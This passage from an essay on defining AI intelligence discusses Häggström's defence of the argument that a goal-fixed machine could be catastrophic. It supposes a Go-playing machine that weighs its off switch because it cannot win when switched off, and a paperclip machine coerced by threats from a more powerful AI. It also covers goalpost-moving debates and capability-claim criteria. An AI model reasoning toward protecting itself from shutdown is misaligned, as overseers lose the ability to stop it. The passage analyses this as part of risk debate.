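The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which claims that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its original goal.

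Häggström allows for some exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will build and look after a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine rewrites its goal because this is now the best way to get paperclips.

He also explains why some thoughts would have no effect on a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. Like us, the machine could consider the statement that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the statement is false, and an intelligent machine is good at rejecting false statements.

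Müller and Cannon could reply that "bad" doesn't mean that. Häggström concedes that his defence would fail if three disputed philosophical views were all true: that some things are objectively right or wrong, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which, and that an agent who knows will act accordingly. He also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because he assumed from the start that a machine can have a stable goal. He doubts that all three are true, but thinks our uncertainty lowers the risk without removing it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at around 10%.

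Häggström is more convincing about the meaning of "intelligence". Judging what is relevant is a different ability from revising a goal. If a machine's only goal is to win, considering its off switch is useful because it can't win when it is off, but asking whether winning is worthwhile wouldn't help it win. This is a fairly simple explanation for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. A machine could be extremely good at most kinds of frame change, even at creating concepts, and use them all to pursue a goal it never revised.

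The remaining disagreement is mostly about motivation, or whether a machine that understands why killing people is wrong will care. We can't settle this by choosing a definition of intelligence. Even if we define intelligence so that it requires good goals, we can still ask whether somebody might build a machine that isn't "intelligent" but is capable enough to kill us.

It is also unclear whether real AI systems will have a single fixed goal. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. AI systems trained on human writing may be just as unclear about what they want, in which case Müller and Cannon would be right that these systems can change their goals. But people who think hard about their goals sometimes end up with worse ones, as some recruits to violent movements do. Müller and Cannon mention that a superintelligent being might conclude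 that human extinction is the best outcome, though they don't advocate this view. Their objection is reassuring only if reflection reliably leads to goals that are safe for us.

The argument also doesn't depend on the full orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligent machine could have any goal. It only requires that the machine could have a goal that is disastrous for us. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, possibly amounting to a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

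### Two charges of bad faith

People who deny that machines are intelligent are often accused of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. *El test de Einstein*, a humorous column in El País, lists examples. Chess stopped counting as a test of intelligence after a machine beat the world champion. Machines then won at Go and poker, predicted the shapes of proteins, proved theorems and passed for human in conversation, but none of this counted either. Now they are expected to discover general relativity, which nearly all humans would fail to do.

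People often discover that a test of intelligence was weaker evidence than they believed, and they can then reasonably drop it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he said he had been wrong to think chess required thought. He had moved the goalposts, but with good reason, because Deep Blue was clearly not intelligent in other ways.

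The charge of moving the goalposts is fair if someone can't say what was wrong with the old test except that a machine passed it. It also helps to check when they adopted the new one. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that AGI would have to invent conjectures and not just prove them, so he can't have chosen this standard to play down the proofs of 2026. The critics who once treated chess as a test of intelligence are mostly not the ones who now favour the Einstein test, so critics as a group can seem to move the goalposts even when no individual has changed their standard. Sceptics can protect themselves from the charge by saying in advance what result would change their minds.

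The opposite charge is that people choose a definition because current systems meet it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers, wrote in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that these parts were simply the ones the models were good at, such as translating and writing code. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to the facts, but didn't explain why these abilities mattered less.

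Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have since claimed that AGI has arrived. Legg called this premature in September 2026, according to CNA, and Hassabis said at Davos that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" has itself been a marketing term since John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

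A commercial motive is a good reason to examine a definition closely, but it doesn't make the definition wrong. Strict definitions can also serve commercial interests, for instance when a company's rival has just announced an AGI. A better check is to apply the definition to cases its supporters didn't have in mind. If someone defines intelligence as the ability to write fluently about any subject, they have to accept that a brilliant engineer who writes badly isn't intelligent. If they hesitate, they probably chose the definition to suit a particular machine.

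### Definitions and values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI is neutral. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, which means that the word both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Defining it requires deciding which abilities are worth having, and people with different values will decide differently.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't count how well a machine does things people do unpaid. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether it can make $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested sending it into an ordinary American home to make coffee. A machine could meet one of these standards and fail the others.

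The instrumental definition involves a value judgement as well. If intelligence is only the ability to achieve given goals, a machine can be perfectly intelligent and never question an order. If intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, a more intelligent machine may argue with its owner or refuse to obey. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask which kind we want to build. People who admire a scientist's ability to revise a goal may not want that ability in a machine that runs a power station.

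*Unsocial Intelligence* concludes that the people whom AI will affect should have a say in what it becomes, for instance through citizens' assemblies. Both it and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) point out that researchers dispute the meaning of "general" and "intelligence". Public involvement makes sense when a definition guides research funding or appears in a law, but it is less useful when we only want to predict what a system can do. Our values may lead us to ask whether a machine outperforms people at most paid work, but the answer depends on how well the machine performs.

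### What a capability claim should specify

A claim about what AI can do is much easier to judge if it specifies the task, the frame and any other help that people supplied, the verifier (whatever decides whether the answer succeeds), and the people we are comparing the machine with. For example, someone might say that AI can do creative mathematics and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| What to specify | In the Riemann case |
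|---|---|
| Task | Prove a conjecture from 1859 |
| Frame supplied | The conjecture itself, and existing tools such as theta lifts |
| Help given | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work |
| Verifier | Lean, which checks every step |
| Comparison group | All the mathematicians who had tried since 1859 |

The achievement is still astonishing with these details filled in. But it isn't evidence that Claude could have come up with Riemann's conjecture, or done the whole thing without Alpöge.

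Negative claims need the same details. Someone might say that AI can't do open-ended research, and cite the agent-written papers that reviewers rejected in Kapoor and colleagues' study. The task and the verifier are fairly clear, but we also need a comparison group. Leading AI conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive, nearly all of which have human authors. To learn how far behind the agents are, we would have to give human researchers the same questions, time and budget, and send their papers to the same reviewers without saying who wrote them.
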